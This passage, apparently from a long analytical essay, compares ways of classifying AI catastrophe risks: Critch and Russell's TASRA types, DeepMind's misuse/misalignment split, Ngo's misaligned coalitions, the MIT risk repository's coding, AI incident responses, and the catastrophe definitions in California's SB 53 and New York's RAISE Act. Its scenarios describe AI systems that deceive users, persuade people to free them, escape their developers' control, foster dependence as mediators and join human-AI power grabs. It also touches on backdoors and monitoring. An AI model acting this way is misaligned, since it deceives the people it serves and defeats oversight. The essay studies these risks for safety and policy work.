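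Eventually the AI systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping a host of 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This outcome reflects the AIs' values, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly chose this future because he cared more about his business, which suggests misuse. It may also have been an accident by the technology's makers or the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob. Grace concludes that the disaster required both Bob's choice and the AIs' values, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than a weird exception.

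TASRA avoids choosing between Bob and the AI by considering neither and classifying the case by the software's developers. Bob is a customer, so his suspicion doesn't affect the type. If dozens of companies developed the strategy software, the case is Type 1. If one company developed it and its managers shared Bob's suspicion, the case is Type 4.

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo argued that the two will look more and more alike as AI systems become agents. Misusing an agent means telling it to do something harmful on its own, and after that instruction it may behave just like an agent that started doing harm without being told to.

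The defenses overlap too. Tools for monitoring users can also monitor AI systems. Checking whether a model will suddenly stop behaving well is similar to checking it for a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change what it does. Preventing one AI from using a secret message to make another misbehave is similar to preventing a human from doing so with a cleverly worded prompt.

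Ngo thinks it matters more who the actors are and how powerful they are. If terrorists are the ones likely to build biological weapons, releasing AI models openly looks dangerous. If the main threat is a state, which will have powerful AI regardless, open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one deployed throughout a major military.

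Ngo therefore proposes the category of *misaligned coalitions*, groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Ngo says outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. This fits the general's coup, because a security service watching from outside would see ministries falling under hostile control and would have to respond before it could find out who was giving the orders.

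DeepMind's paper partly supports Ngo, since it lists monitoring and access restrictions as defenses against both misuse and misalignment. But Shah and colleagues also want to train models that don't have harmful aims, which wouldn't help against a user who has them. The idea of a coalition also doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, in which nobody needs to seize anything, or a company's honest mistake.

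### Using both labels

The agent-centric schemes leave out most of what an AI's makers knew. DeepMind's scheme gives the same label to a laboratory that believed its tests and one that ignored its researchers. TASRA leaves out the AI's goals, so it gives the same type to a prototype that persuades someone to let it out of the laboratory and one that a contractor leaves on a train.

Recording both the TASRA type and DeepMind's category, for example "Type 4, misalignment", works for most of the six scenarios. The four that DeepMind's definitions class as misalignment get different TASRA types, but the shared category shows an investigator that they may have a common technical cause. The Production Web and gradual disempowerment are both "Type 1, structural", which is reasonable because they are nearly the same scenario. A disaster can be both misalignment and willful indifference, so there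 is no need to argue over which it is. Critch took a similar view in 2021, comparing agent-focused and process-focused explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other.

Using two labels still doesn't settle whether the AI systems in the Production Web were misaligned with their owners. Kosoy and Christiano disagreed with Critch about what those systems would do, so they would also disagree about the agent-centric label.

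The two labels must also describe the same thing. If an analyst counts the whole web of companies as the technology under TASRA but only one company's AI under DeepMind's scheme, "Type 1, misalignment" might wrongly suggest that fixing that company's AI would have been enough.

Both labels also omit what Bob knew. An analyst could add more labels, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does with its separate dimensions. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents, and it marks the other three dimensions, including whether a human or an AI is responsible, as "variable". That entry is fair for a whole class of scenarios, but in Bob's case an analyst would need to record what he knew.

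The labels also don't show what to work on first, since Critch and Christiano could have agreed on every label in the table and still advised a new researcher differently. Critch thought the researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain with one another, because companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want. Christiano thought research on aligning individual systems was the easiest way to make progress.

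## Checking a classification and putting it to use

Two analysts can answer TASRA's questions about the same disaster and arrive at different types. Critch and Russell did not test how often this happens. Small disagreements add up in a decision tree. Suppose two analysts agree on each question 90% of the time, independently of the other questions. They would agree in 90% of cases on whether a disaster is Type 1, but in only 59% on all five answers.

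The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by who caused them and whether they were intended, so it gives some idea of how hard this is to do.

### How the MIT repository codes entity and intent

Slattery and colleagues coded published descriptions of risks, not real events. Three of them divided up the risks, each coding a share alone and taking difficult ones to the team. They followed the wording of the source and tried not to infer intentions it didn't mention. They could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks (86%) by entity, intent and timing. Most of the other entries gave too little information or, like one that read only "Governance - Regulation", didn't describe a risk at all.

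The paper reports two agreement figures, both for the earlier step of choosing which documents to include. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 randomly selected articles (91%), but very few random articles would have qualified, so two people who rejected everything would have agreed perfectly. The reviewers later agreed on all of the full-text documents that both checked, about a tenth of the total. Neither figure measures whether two people would assign the same entity or intent to a risk, though readers could easily mistake them for a measure of coding quality. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested agreement on coding and recommend doing so with outside coders.

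Any such test would have to allow for agreement by chance. The repository attributes 42% of risks to AI, 38% to humans, and 20% not clearly to either. Two people who assigned these labels at random in those proportions would agree 36% of the time.

The team's early difficulties suggest where coders would disagree. The team started from Yampolskiy's matrix but found "cause" too broad a category, because intent and timing also seemed to be causes. They renamed it "actor", then "entity" after an expert objected that people use guns to kill people, but guns are not actors. Two coders also found the definitions of intent too vague, so the team rewrote them.

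The results vary a lot by subject:

| Kind of risk | Human / AI / other | Intentional / unintentional / other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% / 14% / 10% | 85% / 3% / 13% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81% / 6% / 13% | 82% / 1% / 17% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 8% / 74% / 18% | 52% / 14% / 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 65% / 10% / 25% | 40% / 45% / 15% |
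| Concentration of power | 69% / 6% / 25% | 35% / 33% / 31% |
| Loss of human agency | 26% / 24% / 50% | 13% / 39% / 48% |

Slattery and colleagues conclude that the literature consistently presents malicious use as something humans do on purpose, and is less coherent about risks such as loss of human agency. This is a finding about the literature, and only one person coded each risk. The consistency also comes partly from how the category is defined, since one called "malicious actors and misuse" will naturally fill up with deliberate human acts. The even split for concentration of power may be accurate too, because some writers mean a deliberate power grab and others mean an unplanned result of how much AI costs to develop.

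More than half of the risks from AI pursuing its own goals (the third row) count as intentional, and in nearly all of those the intention is the AI's. TASRA's question 4 concerns only the creators' intentions, so the repository's overall figure of 35% for intentional risks is a poor guide to how many would be Type 5 or 6.

### How the repository coded TASRA

The tables published with the repository classify TASRA as a whole, not type by type. They list it under both human and AI causes, and under both intentional and unintentional risks. They place it in only four of the repository's 24 subdomains: cyberattacks and weapons, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness.

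Three of the six types can be traced in Slattery and colleagues' descriptions of these subdomains. The description of cyberattacks and weapons cites TASRA on terrorism, which matches Type 5. The description of competitive dynamics cites it on developers who let their products cause pollution or mental illness, which is Type 4. Lab leaks and addictive products, two of the examples of Type 2, appear under lack of capability or robustness.

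The last two placements fit poorly. A monopoly can be willfully indifferent even if it has no competitors, and the advice bot in Critch and Russell's story did harm because it worked well enough that millions of people followed its advice.

TASRA is also missing from two subdomains where a reader might look for it. One is AI pursuing its own goals, although Critch and Russell discuss deception and self-preservation. The other is multi-agent risks, although the Production Web is almost entirely about them. Only 7% of the documents in the repository cover multi-agent risks, so omitting TASRA makes the gap in coverage look slightly bigger than it is.

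In Slattery and colleagues' paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps the two numbers. Someone who took TASRA's codes from the paper and looked them up on the website would wrongly conclude that Critch and Russell wrote about fraud. The database gives a quotation and page number as evidence for its entries, so a reader who doubts a code can check it against the source document.

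### Who answers for real incidents

A "yes" to question 1 means that one group is primarily answerable for the technology, whether or not anyone holds that group to account. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, using 4,743 associated news stories and other reports. It records who developed and deployed each system and who was harmed, then studies the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

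The editors set out to collect official statements from the companies involved, but only five of the 163 reports they tagged were official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. The other 97% were items such as comments to journalists and reactions from victims or lawmakers. One of the five was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had run into a toddler at a shopping center. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn from the incidents but didn't explain what they had learned.

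Companies also shifted blame to their suppliers and customers. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher blamed the outside firm that had supplied the articles. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer noted that customers could adjust the model themselves. An analyst who relied on such statements to answer question 1 would name a different culprit depending on whom the reporter had called.

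Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't necessarily lead to more accountability. In almost 45% of all incidents, one organization had both developed and deployed the system, which should make it easy to know whom to ask, but these made up only 33% of the incidents with responses. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and in 29% of those with responses. Most incidents where both were unknown involved deepfakes.

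The evidence for the first comparison is thin. The gap is only about six incidents, since 33% of 48 is 16 and 45% would have been about 22. The second difference is much larger, but it comes from comparing unlike things. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, the only people left to respond are victims, schools, police and politicians. Their outrage shows that they wanted someone held accountable, whether or not anyone was.

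The identity of the victim may also matter. Microsoft offered the public a blog post after Tay, but it opened an official investigation within a month of another of its systems harming an organization. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative and warn that the database depends on news coverage, almost all of it in English, and on a few editors who submit most of the reports. Its percentages therefore describe only the incidents in the database.

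### Several labels instead of one

An analyst can avoid forcing a case into one type by describing it along several dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven and suggests countermeasures for each. The paper assigns labels but does not score probability or severity.

| Dimension | Options | Example of a matching measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
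| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Customer identity checks for intentional harm |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Tests of dangerous capabilities for the first |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Ways to see what AI agents are doing |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Maps of how agents interact |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Hazard analysis designed for complex systems |
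| Reach | Harm stays with those involved, or spills over to outsiders | Impact assessments for spillovers |
| Order | Direct or second-order effects | Evaluation in real-world use |

These options allow 192 combinations, compared with TASRA's six types. The extra detail is most useful for Type 1, which TASRA assigns after a single answer. The paper gives the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control. A regulator learns more from the labels "multi-agent" and "non-linear" than from "diffusion of responsibility", because the first two give a reason to study how the trading programs affected one another.

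But more labels mean more chances to apply one wrongly. The paper classes the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as internalized, meaning the harm falls mostly on those directly involved. Yet its example of such an attack is a released biological agent, which could infect people who had no connection with the attacker, so the harm spills over by the paper's own definition. For gradual loss of control, the paper also lists competency as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table.

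The seven dimensions also leave out what the creators expected. The only options for intent are intentional and unintentional, with no separate category for a company that foresees harm and allows it, so Types 2, 3 and 4 would all be unintentional. A fuller record would combine the two schemes by giving the TASRA type along with polarity and linearity.

### A checklist for other people's classifications

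Someone who receives a finished classification, such as "Type 3" in a report on a failed product, can test it with a few questions:

- **What exactly did the analyst classify?** A model, a company and an industry can each give a different type for the same disaster.
- **Which harm, and as of what date?** A company that expected job losses may not have expected deaths, and it may have learned of the danger after the release.
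- **Whose intent counts?** It could be the creator's, the user's or the AI's.
- **Does the evidence of what people expected date from before the harm?** Later statements are open to hindsight and self-interest.
- **Could the analyst answer "unknown"?** If not, some of the answers are probably guesses.
- **Did a second person classify the case independently?** If the report gives an agreement figure, check which task it measures.
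- **Which single answer would change the type?** If that answer rests on one anonymous source, the type does too.

The last question is often the quickest way to find the weak point, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Remedies for each type

Critch and Russell propose different remedies for different types. Some have aged better than others.

| Type | Proposed remedy | Outlook in 2026 |
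| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, diffusion of responsibility | Regulate algorithms like food and drugs, and oversee how they interact worldwide | Still needed, but hard to build |
| 2, bigger than expected | Make systems limit their own impact and adjust to the number of copies running | Feasible for models a company hosts, much less so for downloaded ones |
| 3, worse than expected | Make systems learn what people want instead of seeking approval | A good diagnosis without a finished method |
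| 4, willful indifference | Audits, records of users' well-being and interpretable systems | The readiest to use |
| 5, criminal weaponization | Protect programs against modification | Relevant mainly to models that people can download |
| 6, state weaponization | AI mediators and shared control of powerful systems | Speculative |

#### Overseeing the algorithmic economy

AI, like food, can cause harms too small for any one person to notice. A diner can't detect the effect of a trace of lead in one meal, but years of such meals can damage mental health across a population, so regulators test food and make shops keep records. A job applicant in the Self-Fulfilling Pessimism story has the same difficulty as the diner, because they see only a rejection and not the loop connecting employers, police and the algorithm.

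Critch and Russell suggest that a diagram language like UML, which engineers use to document computer systems and the people who work with them, could help regulators classify algorithms. They also suggest making companies account for their computing resources as they do for money or controlled substances. They quote Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND research organization, who proposed to the US Senate in 2023 that companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models, with thresholds such as 1,000 AI chips or 100 billion parameters.

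Reports like these are useful for finding the biggest developers, but they would miss much of Type 1. The trading programs in the flash crash were not giant models, and the Self-Fulfilling Pessimism story doesn't require one either. Such systems are dangerous because of how they affect one another. Critch and Russell want an institution to monitor these effects and to check whether people could still shut down or redirect what they call the "algorithmic economy". They leave open whether it should be a government agency, an international body, a professional organization or the whole public. They also warn that rules adopted in only a few places may move harmful algorithms elsewhere instead of stopping them.

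#### Limiting impact

For Type 2, Critch and Russell want an AI system to predict how much an action would change the world and avoid large changes outside its job. The advice bot, for example, should not affect unemployment. But a bot that checked each reply separately would find a negligible effect every time, because no single conversation changes unemployment noticeably.

Critch and Russell's second idea, scope sensitivity, deals with this better. A system that has a count of its running copies can act more cautiously as the number grows. For example, a bot with a million users could recommend several different parks instead of sending everyone to the same one at lunchtime. A company that hosts its own model can count users easily. But in the story Critch and Russell use to illustrate this type, people can download the advice bot and use it offline, so the bot would have no way to get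 the count and the remedy would fail.

#### Learning what people want

The main technical proposal for Type 3 is the *assistance game*. A person and an AI system play as partners, and the system's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it doesn't know and has to learn from the person's behavior. Deception is then a poor strategy, because misleading the person spoils the system's evidence about what they want. The email helper had no such reason to avoid deception, because it was trained on approval alone.

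Critch and Russell admit that the method can still fail if designers set up the game wrongly, and that its simplest form doesn't deal with systems that change what people want. The method also doesn't help Julia, who isn't the user. But the diagnosis has held up well. When OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training in 2025, it rewarded approval much as the company in the story did.

#### Audits and interpretability

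Audits look most suitable for Type 4, because outside reviewers already carry them out. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The harder problem is that a system may be too opaque to analyze, as it was for X-corp's auditors.

Critch and Russell wanted developers to replace or refine deep learning so that people could follow a system's decisions. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explaining an opaque model after the fact is worse than building an understandable one. The leading developers' strongest models are still huge neural networks, so auditors have to rely on tests, records and partial explanations. That makes Critch and Russell's less technical proposal, keeping records of how products affect users' well-being, more useful. An auditor could have used such records to question X-corp without understanding its algorithm.

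#### Protection against modification

Critch and Russell propose defending against criminals by scrambling a program so that nobody can remove its safety check. They prefer this to training a model without dangerous examples, because the model might generalize from the safe ones and do the dangerous task anyway.

A company that hosts its model can keep the check on its own servers, so it has little need for scrambling. Scrambling would matter more for models that people run themselves, like those behind the Malian surveillance platform. But it would help only if developers applied it before release, because it can't protect a model whose ordinary, editable version is already in circulation.

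#### Mediators

For Type 6, Critch and Russell describe an experiment that could lead to AI mediators. Bob has the controller for a video game but doesn't know the goal. Alice can see the goal but has no controller. She can write Bob a message, which costs points, or pick a free one from a list drafted by an AI called Medi. The team's score is Bob's result minus the cost of Alice's messages, so Medi helps by suggesting useful messages. In a later version, Alice and Bob each have their own goals, and Medi can propose a contract between them.

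Negotiating a peace treaty is very different from playing this game, and another of Critch and Russell's stories shows how AI mediation could go wrong. In the Corrupt Mediator, their example of Type 3, governments use AI to negotiate laws and treaties, and its developers reward it for engagement. The AI settles small disputes to the satisfaction of the officials involved, but makes the agreements so complicated that governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. A mediator meant to prevent Type 6 disasters could therefore cause a Type 3 disaster, so it would need the safeguards for both.

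### A duty to prevent harm and blame after it

The party best able to prevent a harm is often not to blame for it. In 2023, AI-generated nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Richards and colleagues describe how parents demanded action from the school, even though the incident happened over the summer and off school grounds. The principal promised to raise awareness, the police investigated, and the case prompted calls for new laws. The school hadn't made the images and perhaps couldn't have stopped them, but it could teach students not to make more.

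Question 1 in TASRA is about who is accountable for technology that already exists, but many of the remedies assign future work to people who did nothing wrong. No single group is primarily accountable for a Type 1 disaster, yet Critch and Russell give regulators a larger task for Type 1 than for any other type. The lack of a culprit would be a poor reason for a legislature to do nothing.

The cause of a risk doesn't determine the best way to prevent it. Better technical standards can stop a careless employee from deleting a database, and better training can stop managers from releasing an AI that deceives its testers. Slattery and colleagues blur the distinction between cause and prevention when they suggest that regulators use training requirements for risks that stem from human decisions and technical standards for those that stem from AI. Elsewhere, though, they note that many "AI risks"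 require human intervention during design, development or governance.

### How two state laws define catastrophe

California's SB 53 puts the duty to prevent harm on developers of the most advanced models. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts with what is foreseeable and then adds conditions about scale and about what the model does. The developer's activities must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

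- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed a stricter definition in its RAISE Act in June 2025, requiring at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Apart from weapons, it covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer's activities only if that person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the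 bill brought the law closer to California's.

The crime test oddly mixes the two approaches to classification. Murder and theft depend on a state of mind, so whoever applies the test has to imagine a person in the AI's place and decide what that person would have intended. TASRA's classification doesn't depend on the AI's state of mind, and SB 53 doesn't require that the developer meant any harm.

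The table compares the two on several cases. It assumes that a model covered by SB 53 was involved and, except in the last two rows, that the damage was large enough.

| Case | TASRA type | Within SB 53's definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The freight agent escapes, and its managers had honestly thought it safe | 3 | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable |
| The managers are the same, but an ordinary bug jams the ports | 3 | Probably not, because the agent neither escapes nor commits a listed crime |
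| The freight agent escapes after the managers ignored their testers | 4 | Yes |
| A gang builds a hacking tool on the model and directs every step | 5, if the gang counts as the creator | Probably not, because people are supervising it |
| The email helper makes people distrustful over several years | 3 | No, because there is no single deadly or costly incident |
| The Production Web slowly uses up water and farmland | 1 | Doubtful, for the same reason |

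SB 53 handles shared responsibility better than the tree in one respect, because several developers can each count as materially contributing to the same incident, and nobody has to decide which of them was primarily accountable. But the law covers only harm from a single incident, which excludes most of the slow, cumulative harms in Critch and Russell's stories. It also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which removes part of Type 6.

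The foreseeability test could apply to a firm like Corvo, which TASRA gives the milder label because its ignorance is sincere. The law also requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize the results when they release a new frontier model. Those documents will give future analysts a dated record of what the company expected before anything went wrong, which they usually lack when they answer question 3.
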